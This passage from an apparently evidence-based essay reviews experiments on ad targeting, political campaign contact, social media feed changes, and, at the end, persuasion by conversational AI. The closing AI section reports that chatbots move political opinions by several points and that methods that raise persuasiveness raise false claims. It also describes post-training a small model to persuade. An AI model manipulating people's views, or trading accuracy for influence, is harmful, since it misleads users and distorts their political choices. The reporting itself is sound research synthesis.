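The same arithmetic further weakens Doctorow's example of Procter & Gamble. If half of each sale is profit, the $100 million a year in online ads that the company cut needed to produce $200 million a year in sales to pay for themselves. That is about 0.3% of the company's annual sales of roughly $65 billion, and nobody would notice a change that small among the other things that affect demand for its products.

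eBay ran a more informative test by switching off some of the ads it bought on search engines. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found that ads shown to people who had searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. Those people were already on their way to the site. On other searches, the ads won purchases from new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had put the returns several times too high. eBay was unusually famous, and a shop that nobody has heard of might get much more from the same ads.

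### What targeting is worth to a seller

The best evidence that targeting has commercial value comes from Meta. Many online shops put Meta's code on their websites, which reports each purchase to the company. Meta uses the reports to train a model that predicts who will buy, and then shows the shops' ads to those people. Privacy laws and changes to phones and browsers threaten this data. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured what more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram would lose without it.

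A model that predicts purchases might just find people who would have bought anyway, as eBay's ads did. The researchers therefore withheld each ad from a random share of the people Meta had chosen and counted only the extra customers among those who could see it. For a small part of each campaign, they had Meta look for people likely to click on the ad rather than buy, which it can predict without data from other websites, and again withheld the ad at random. The median cost of winning an extra customer was $38.16 with the outside data and would rise 31%, to $49.93, without it.

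*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, the team's 2023 conference presentation, shows how much advertisers differ. An advertiser at the 10th percentile won about 5 extra customers for every $1,000 it spent, while one at the 90th percentile won about 190. Using purchases six months later, the researchers also found that a long-term customer cost 16% more to win without offsite data. Losing the data hurt small advertisers more than large ones.

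Meta would like to keep these data, so it has an interest in the result. However, only 6% of eligible advertisers opted out, which left little room to select favorable campaigns. A more serious limitation is that only a small share of ads lost the data. If every advertiser lost them at once, ad prices might fall and Meta might find other ways to predict purchases. The estimates also leave out the value of privacy to the people whose purchases Meta records.

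The 31% shows that Meta can find people whose behaviour an ad will change, not just people who already wanted the product. It doesn't measure the effect of matching different messages to different people, because each shop's ads stayed the same and only the audience changed. It also doesn't capture the whole value of choosing an audience, because the alternative was still an audience of likely clickers.

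A tool like this can be worth billions to sellers while having no effect on nearly everyone who sees the ads. At the median costs, $1,000 wins 26 extra customers with the outside data and 20 without them. If the ads cost $10 per thousand showings, an invented but realistic price, $1,000 buys 100,000 showings. With the data, the ads win one extra customer for every 3,800 showings, and the data account for 6 customers in 100,000 showings. But advertisers spending $10 billion at these rates would need about $3 billion more to win as many customers without the data.

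A company's revenue is poor evidence of how much it can influence any one person. Google and Meta could earn what they do even if their ads were only slightly better than the alternatives at reaching the few people who will respond. A shop can also make a good profit if one viewer in 4,000 buys something, whereas winning over one voter in 4,000 rarely changes the result of an election.

### Campaign contact in general elections

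In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact such as mail and visits to voters' homes. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. They then ran nine more experiments with Working America, an organisation affiliated with American trade unions. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

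They found effects in two rare circumstances. One was when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and measured their opinions immediately. Those effects faded before the vote, and tactics that worked early usually stopped working as the election approached. A campaign that tested its messages in the spring could therefore overestimate their effectiveness.

The other was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing side invested heavily in finding the voters who would object to it. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a short summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman describe how an abortion-rights group in Oregon surveyed voters in 2008 to find those who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that their senator did not. The letters changed votes. Few campaigns can do this, because it requires an incumbent whose own supporters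 disagree with him on an important issue and don't know it.

Working America also used early experiments to measure which voters were changing their minds, and then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and experience. In another it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race. These are the largest gains from political targeting in the field evidence here, but they come from two races picked out as successes, and a conversation costs far more than an online ad.

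The average effect of zero is based on little evidence about television. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the 40 earlier studies included only one published field experiment on candidates' television ads, and it was too small to compare one ad with another. Political consultants also complain that academics test very small amounts of advertising. One pollster compared this to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health.

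### A whole campaign's online ads

A 2020 campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, answered the potato chip complaint. Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months trying to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The experiment covered 2 million voters whom statistical models rated as open to persuasion. Acronym randomly kept about 290,000 of them from receiving the ads and showed ads to the rest an average of 754 times each.

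The ads changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. This average could conceal opposite effects, since ads attacking Trump might encourage Joe Biden's supporters to vote and discourage Trump's. The researchers found some sign of this, with turnout rising by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and falling by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The interval for the difference runs from 0 to 1.4 points, so the evidence for a difference is weak. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72% of them, so they added a comparison by predicted support for Trump.

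If the estimates are right, the campaign brought out about 1,800 extra voters in the Biden-leaning group and kept about 1,300 in the Trump-leaning group at home, across five states. Biden's narrowest win in those states was in Arizona, by about 10,500 votes. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide that election, though some commentators had suggested otherwise.

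But Acronym designed its ads mainly to change how people voted, and American voting records show only whether someone voted. A person who switched from Trump to Biden would look the same in these data as a person who ignored all 754 ads. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about the ads' effect on turnout but very little about whether they persuaded people.

### Removing political ads before the 2020 election

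A collaboration between Meta and academics, which also ran trials of the feed algorithm, tested the effects of political ads by removing them. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, March 2026) describes the experiment. For the six weeks before the vote, Meta replaced every political ad with a non-political one for random groups drawn from 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Another group on Facebook lost only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. The academics controlled the paper's text, and Meta could not block publication.

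Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Trump, the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations. Trump did slightly better among people who lost only the list-targeted ads, but that result wasn't significant after adjustment for the number of tests. It was probably due to chance, since removing all political ads, including the list-targeted ones, had no such effect.

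The study also found that campaigns' use of targeting had little in common with Nix's pitch. Advertisers used their own data to help select the audience for 62% of the political ads that Facebook users saw. But campaigns mostly used the data to reach people who already agreed with them, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads, 46% were meant to raise donations and 26% to persuade.

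If Democrats see mainly Democratic ads and Republicans see mainly Republican ones, removing all the ads from Meta's platforms could produce a null result for Trump's overall vote even if both parties' ads work. Allcott and colleagues therefore estimated how much the ads helped each party among its own supporters. Together, the two parties gained an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 Facebook users, where winning a voter from the other side counts as two. The interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true figure could be zero.

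The advertising could also be good value. A party's advantage in presidential ads among its own supporters cost about $1.39 per user over the six weeks. That works out at 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30, compared with about 6 votes per $1,000 in an earlier study of television ads. The experiment is compatible with the ads having no effect and with their being five times as cost-effective as television ads. At 14 votes per $1,000, about $750,000 of extra advertising would have bought a margin the size of Biden's in Arizona if the effect kept growing in proportion to spending and Trump's campaign didn't respond, but neither assumption is safe.

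### What an average near zero leaves open

Allcott and colleagues also converted the results of earlier online trials into votes per 1,000 ad showings. Their standard errors imply these confidence intervals:

| Election | Votes per 1,000 showings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| US state legislatures, 2012 | 0.9 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.9 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
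| US House elections in Florida, 2018 | −0.4 | −16.0 to 15.2 |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 23.1 | −4.8 to 50.9 |
| US presidential election, 2020 | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.74 |

None of the six estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, but five are positive. The most precise, from 2020, rules out an effect larger than about one vote per 1,300 showings. That excludes anything like mind control, but the difference between a true figure of 0.35 and zero would matter a great deal to a campaign that buys 100 million showings.

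The trials are also more informative about some elections than others. By the last weeks of an American presidential race, most people have chosen a side and have seen hundreds of ads from both. Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns change minds more easily in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. The Mexican estimate, from ads telling people how their local government had performed, fits this pattern but is so imprecise that it could be noise.

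These experiments also mostly compare ads with no ads, so they don't show whether matching messages to individuals in a real election would work better than sending everyone the best message. Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, took a step towards such a test in the Dutch city of Utrecht. Researchers asked residents which local issue mattered most to them, and shortly before the 2018 council election posted some of them a card about that issue in the style of the Labour party. Recipients became more likely to say they would vote Labour, but they were no more likely to vote for it. The comparison involved only 86 people in an election with 16 parties, so it had little chance of detecting an effect on votes. Nobody received an untargeted card, so the experiment couldn't measure any gain from targeting.

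### Testing ads instead of profiling voters

Hewitt and colleagues' archive shows how much a campaign might gain by testing several ads and showing everyone the best one. The company Swayable ran all 146 experiments as survey tests for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, so they measured immediate effects on people who had agreed to watch. The table gives the average effect on voting intentions and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, both in percentage points. The last column gives the expected effect of the best of five ads, calculated by assuming that effects follow a bell curve and that the campaign's tests correctly identify the best ad.

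| Races | Average ad | Standard deviation | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The best of five ads would be about 45% to 75% more persuasive than the average one. Real campaigns would gain less, because their tests are noisy. In the presidential experiments, about 700 people saw a typical ad, far too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points. Even so, simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a campaign might do best to spend more than 10% of its media budget on testing.

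Campaigns can't easily replace the tests with expertise. The researchers had assistants code each ad for its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it offered new facts. These features explained very little of the difference in how well the ads persuaded people, and those that seemed to help in 2018 didn't in 2020. The results give campaigns reason to doubt consultants who sell a theory of persuasion, whether it concerns personality or attack ads.

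Hewitt and colleagues did not compare testing with profiling, and a campaign can do both. In the experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, matched ads beat the best single ad, but finding the matches took many thousands of test participants. Testing for one good ad requires fewer people and no personal data about voters, so it is more practical for most campaigns.

Ad testing has also spread quickly. Swayable tested ads in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022. Hewitt and colleagues worry that this will increase the influence of money, since a better ad is worth most to a campaign that can afford to show it to millions of people. A law against using personal data in political advertising would not remove that advantage.

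## Experiments and exposure studies on social media platforms

A social media company can influence people without ads, because it also chooses which posts they see. Shoshana Zuboff and the insiders in *The Social Dilemma* argue that this lets companies steer what people feel and believe. Researchers can't test that claim with experiments on ads, but since 2010 they have tested it by changing what people see in their feeds. Most of the changes had tiny or no detectable effects, though two recent experiments on X found larger ones.

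### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether moods spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group of users saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

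When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Users wrote fewer than 200 words each that week, on average, so hiding positive posts led every five people to write about one fewer positive word between them.

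Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings. "I'm not happy" contains a positive word, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post without feeling gloomier. The researchers acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That figure describes a change in wording across the site and doesn't show that anyone felt noticeably worse.

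Some later papers make the experiment sound more impressive than it was. *Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a 2025 study of social media and resilience, says the experiment highlighted "the powerful influence of curated content on user emotional states". *Do Informational and Emotional Elements Differ*, a study of Chinese health forums, says the experiment's data covered 20 years, apparently a confusion with an older study that Kramer and his co-authors cite.

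Many critics objected to the experiment itself, accusing the researchers of toying with users' emotions without consent, according to Know Your Meme's *Facebook Emotional Contagion Experiment*. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook was not obliged to follow the usual rules for research on people, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

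### The voting message of 2010

Facebook's experiment on voter turnout measured what people did, which could be checked against public records. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, 60 million adults who opened Facebook saw a message encouraging them to vote. It included a button to tell friends they had voted and photos of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the photos, and 613,000 saw no message.

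Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million Facebook users to voting records. People who saw a get-out-the-vote message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

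Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 among the close friends of people who saw it. The estimate for friends is less certain. It amounts to 1.8 points of turnout, and simulations in which the message had no effect on friends usually gave results between −1.3 and +1.2 points. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. It found a direct effect of 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44, and estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes.

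Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* credited the 2010 message with 340,000 votes, more than four fifths of which come from the less certain estimate. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* noted that users took part "unwittingly". Cory Doctorow cited the experiment as evidence against mind control, but one of his two figures, 0.39 percentage points, is the effect on people who saw the message, while the other, 280,000 votes, is the effect on their friends.

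The message wasn't meant to change anyone's opinion, but a platform could use one like it to help a candidate. If a platform showed the message only to one party's supporters in a state, and 2 million of them saw it, an effect of 0.39 percentage points would give that party 7,800 more votes. Facebook chose the groups at random, so the experiment favoured neither party.

### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

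The Meta researchers and academics who tested removing political ads also ran three experiments on the feed around the 2020 presidential election. Each lasted three months and involved more than 20,000 Facebook users. The researchers were particularly interested in affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave people on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation did not change significantly.

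Another experiment removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that the participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news afterwards, but the researchers detected no change in their opinions.

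Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that "echo chambers" make people more extreme. They compared 23,377 users, some with the normal feed and others with one that showed less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources made up 53.7% of what people saw in the normal feed and 36.2% in the altered one. The change had no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

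People with the altered feed saw about 51 fewer posts a day from like-minded sources, but only 6.9% of the posts the median American Facebook user sees are political. If that share applied here, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day from like-minded sources.

Nick Clegg of Meta welcomed the findings, saying they added to research showing "little evidence" that social media causes harmful polarisation or has any meaningful effect on political attitudes, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. Meta tells advertisers that it can influence customers, but in politics it gains from appearing to have little influence, as James Vicary did once regulators took an interest in his subliminal messages. Clegg also claimed more than the experiments showed. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and changing their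 feeds for three months can't show how those years had affected them. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* was more careful, saying that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm".

### The dispute over Meta's role

As in the study of political ads, the academics controlled the text. They took no money from Meta, published their plans before seeing the data and had the final say over the analysis, but they depended on the company for access and data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the project's independent monitor, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future work.

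In 2024 a group led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst raised another problem with the chronological feed experiment. Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. For part of the study, the control group therefore saw an algorithmic feed with less misinformation than usual, which could make the normal algorithm look less harmful than it is.

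This is a serious objection to any claim about how much misinformation Facebook's algorithm usually spreads, but a weaker one to the findings about attitudes. Even with the emergency measures in place, all three experiments changed what people saw by a lot without detectably changing their opinions.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers have also paid people to deactivate their accounts, which removes everything the platform shows them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) summarise two of these studies in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Leaving Facebook for about a month in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In 2020 the Meta collaboration recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid some of them to stay off for the six weeks before the election. People who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but the difference did not meet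 the researchers' own threshold for significance.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, which also asked people how they felt. It combines the results with earlier studies and estimates that leaving Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. This is a small benefit from giving up the whole platform, and it includes the effect of whatever people did with the time they saved.

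### Who saw Russian propaganda in 2016

During the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook later said that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues estimate in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen the agency's posts. Figures like these measure reach, so they include people who only scrolled past a single post.

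Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Twitter users before and after the campaign and collected every post from the accounts they followed. In the campaign's last month, the average user's timeline contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's timeline contained no Russian posts, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, and most of them presumably supported Trump already.

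People more exposed to the Russian posts didn't change their views on issues any differently from people less exposed. The researchers estimate that the posts changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, so the interval doesn't rule out a shift large enough to matter there. The study also didn't assign exposure at random, and 1% of the sample is only 15 people, so a few unusual users could heavily affect the result. The stronger evidence against a large effect is that the posts mostly reached committed Republicans and were greatly outnumbered by other political content.

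The study covers only Twitter posts, not Russia's hacking of Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led many to doubt the election. If they are right, critics who exaggerated Russia's power over voters helped Russia achieve one of its aims.

### Two experiments that shifted opinions or feelings

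X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept their existing feed. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people giving an answer or following an account after each switch, compared with people who didn't switch.

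| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, unlike any of the effects of switching off. On an index combining all the political questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change which party they supported or increase their affective polarisation.

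The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by activists and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Some of the people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Users who later switch the algorithm off still see posts from the accounts they followed, which may explain why switching it off had no effect. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly.

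In an article for Bocconi University, where Gauthier works, Costa introduced the study by suggesting that an algorithm may be "the most powerful political actor in the room". The result is important, but a 5.5-point shift means that about 55 in every 1,000 people gave a different answer about the Trump investigations.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts in X's algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week.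 Each group had its own control group.

The day after the experiment ended, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). In people's answers to questions inside the feed, anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, and sadness by about 4. The researchers no longer detected any effect on emotions in the survey at the end.

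Piccardi and colleagues say that 2 degrees is as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled in about three years. Nobody measured whether the warmth lasted, so the study doesn't show that a week of milder posts undid three years of polarisation. It is still good evidence that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

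### Why the results differ

The findings from Facebook and X conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues only tested turning Facebook's algorithm off, and found no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues also found none when they turned X's algorithm off. They did find an effect when they turned it on, but this was on views about current issues, which the University of St.Gallen, where another of the researchers works, says may be easier to shift than deeper political identities. Neither study found a change in affective polarisation.

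Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarisation on X, but they chose posts for their hostility. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The size of the experiments doesn't explain the different results. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 degrees, which is a guess, the 2-degree effect on X is about 0.1 standard deviations, and the Facebook experiment was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation about a fifth as big.

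X also shows people more politics than Facebook does. About a third of the posts in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment were political, although the experiment excluded people who saw almost no political posts. About half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' data were political. The Meta experiments ran during the last weeks of a presidential race and just after it, when most people had made up their minds.

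Longer experiments did not find larger effects. A three-month experiment on Facebook found no detectable changes, while a one-week experiment on X changed how participants felt. One reason is the timing of the questions. A question asked inside the feed can detect anger that fades by the next day, while a survey weeks later can detect only effects that have lasted or built up. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm left them with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did, but the study could not show whether this view persisted.

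### What experiments on individuals miss

An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves their friends' feeds mostly as they were. If friends pass on what they see, the control group is also affected, and comparing the two groups will underestimate the platform's effect. In the 2010 voting experiment, 98% of users saw the message with photos, so most people in the control group had friends who had seen it. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found signs of such spreading without changing anyone's feed. Rain in one city changed the emotional content of posts by people there and by their friends in cities where it was dry.

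Algorithms may also change what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and newspapers have a reason to produce more of them, and these posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Switching one user to a different feed can't remove this influence. Measuring it would require changing the algorithm for a whole country, or for a community whose members mostly talk to each other, and comparing the results with similar places where the algorithm stayed the same.

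These experiments could also miss large effects on small groups. Suppose a platform shifts the views of 1% of its users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, about half the smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and 1% of them would be 2.3 million people. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reports that Americans rarely share political misinformation, but that false and inflammatory content circulates widely in some fringe networks.

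None of this is evidence that such hidden effects exist. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 comparisons between groups, by ideology, digital literacy and other traits, and found no significant differences. But they studied only adults who had agreed to take part, so their sample excluded teenagers like the one in *The Social Dilemma*. They recommend that future studies recruit more of the people whom social media might affect most.

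## Controlled experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted on social media that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. *Super-persuasive AI*, from the University of Birmingham, reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman's company was selling the technology and nobody could then check the forecast, so it deserved little more weight than a sales claim.

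Altman didn't say how AI would persuade people, but many others feared that it would use personal data to fit its arguments to each listener. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) connects this fear with the publicity about Cambridge Analytica. A chatbot seemed to offer what Alexander Nix had only advertised, since it can respond to objections and write a new argument for every voter at almost no cost. In experiments, Altman's forecast has held up well in typed conversations, but personal data has added little.

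### GPT-4 with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues called personalisation a "particularly menacing aspect" of AI persuasion and tested it in live debates. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans debated either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers assigned sides at random, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after about ten minutes of debate.

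When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data (95% interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher, which could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

The paper also expresses the 81% as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812), excluding cases in which the two opponents were equally persuasive. The average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Participants in all the other conditions tended to become more attached to the side they had been told to argue, so part of GPT-4's advantage came from avoiding that reaction.

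The targeting gain is the difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, which none of these figures measures. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the value to 0.07 in an *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with personal data, but the interval runs from −3% to +128%. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference.

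The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Later experiments suggest that this limit took away its main advantage.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Kobi Hackenburg, who had tested static GPT-4 messages with Helen Margetts, led three much larger experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Several of the researchers worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body which does not sell chatbots.

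The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on the agreement scale, compared with a control group. This doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people might have moved a lot.

Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much different changes added to the effect:

| Change | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a static message by it | 3.6 |
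| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, AI companies' leading models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The researchers also tried their own post-training. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points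 to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so someone without access to a leading company's best model could still use a persuasive one.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. They put the user's initial rating and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts, and gave all of it to the model that scored replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect measured without personal information, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

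However, a chatbot given no information about a user in advance can still adapt to what the user types, for example by discussing rent with someone who says they are worried about it. The experiments therefore measured the value of that prior information, not the value of adapting during the conversation. Adaptation may partly explain why conversations worked better than static messages. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but their study was far smaller.

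### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The researchers gave the chatbots eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and simply being "as persuasive as you can". Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

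This result led Hackenburg and colleagues to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the AI companies' own models.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

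The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to nearly seven.

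The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the earlier one on microtargeting, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of accurate evidence has to "start grasping at straws". Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarized the finding as AIs persuading equally well whether they tell the truth or lie.

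### Voters in three countries

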